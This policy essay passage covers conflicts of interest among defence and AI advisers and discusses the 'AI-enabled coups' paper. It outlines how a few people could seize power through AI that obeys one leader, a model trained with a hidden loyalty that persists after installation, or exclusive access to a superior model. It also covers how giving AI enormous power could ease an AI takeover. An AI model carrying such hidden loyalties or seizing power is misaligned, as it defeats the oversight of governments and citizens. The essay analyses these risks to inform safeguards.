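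Armies have good reasons to want such people. An officer who has run a model's development knows that a polished demonstration may hide dozens of failures, which a general who has never built software may not realize. Companies likewise need someone who can explain how an intelligence agency will use their product.

Federal law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, and it limits how soon retired senior officers can lobby their old department. These rules work best when a particular contract is at stake and do little about general advice. A reserve officer from an AI company can stay out of every decision about that company and still persuade the Army that it needs far more AI, which benefits the whole industry. A retired NSA director can sit on an AI company's board without lobbying anyone, and his former colleagues may return the company's calls more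 quickly because he is there.

David Sacks's career raises a similar difficulty among the president's advisers. The Associated Press notes that his expertise was in technology investing, not in the technical evaluation of AI models. He stepped down as Trump's AI chief but serves on the president's technology advisory council. Trump has asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. Publishing each adviser's financial interests and recusals alongside that report would let readers judge its advice.

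### Could a few insiders gain unchecked power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that very capable AI could let a handful of people seize control of a country, which would be a far worse failure than a biased test.

In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explains how AI could make coups easier. Without AI, a plotter needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the ministries running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup can fail. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle.

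The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. A developer could train a model with a hidden loyalty that would persist after the government installed the model. Or a small group could have sole access to a model far better than any other at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Secret government reviews bear most directly on the risk that a small group will have sole access to an advanced model. Suppose only five officials and six executives know about a model, and they keep it secret for sound security reasons. A congressional committee can't ask about a model it has never heard of, and rival companies don't know they need to defend against it. The 11 people might have no bad intentions, but if one of them later wanted to use the model against political opponents, only the other ten could object.

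Events in 2026 partly fit this picture. A few officials and companies knew about AI's progress in code-breaking for months before the public did. But at least three companies were making that progress, so nobody could count on a monopoly. The result was a public warning to improve defences, which people trying to gather power would probably not have issued.

Today's military also still needs people to fuel aircraft and guard ministries, even if AI can draft its operations orders. A plot would need many of them, and any one could reveal it. These objections are strong for now, but they would weaken if AI started to speed up its own development, since the leading group could then pull well ahead of its rivals. Autonomous weapons would weaken the objections further. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would allow a separate military command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate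 Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Such a command might impose better discipline on these weapons, but it could also put a large force under the control of fewer people.

Readers of the paper have disagreed about how this danger relates to the danger of AI seizing power for itself. In an online discussion, one participant suggested that the possibility of a human takeover lowers the chances of an AI takeover and of no takeover by the same proportion. Another replied that plotters would have to give AI enormous power with few people left to control it, which would make it much easier for a system with its own aims to take over. If that is right, people who worry mainly about AI escaping human control also have reason to worry about who commands it.

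Overseers can be told that a dangerous model exists, what it can do and who is using it without being given a copy. Sharing copies would increase the risk of theft, because a model held by 50 organisations can be stolen from 50 places. A rule that the NSA must tell the intelligence committees about every unreleased model it asks a company to hold back would have few drawbacks, and would leave fewer secrets with the executive branch alone.

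In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint project with companies. He thinks this would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one company or one state, because several governments would be watching it. But it would also concentrate the most capable systems in one project. If the partners fell out, or the United States came to dominate them, there might be no rival left to notice misuse.

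The coup paper favours buying military AI from several suppliers, which American policy already requires for other reasons. It also recommends that developers and governments build systems that refuse to help with a coup. That advice is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's ruling on Claude, which treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation of the product. A supplier that trained a military model to refuse illegal orders might therefore give the Defense Secretary, who could be the person giving those orders, grounds to call it a supply-chain risk.
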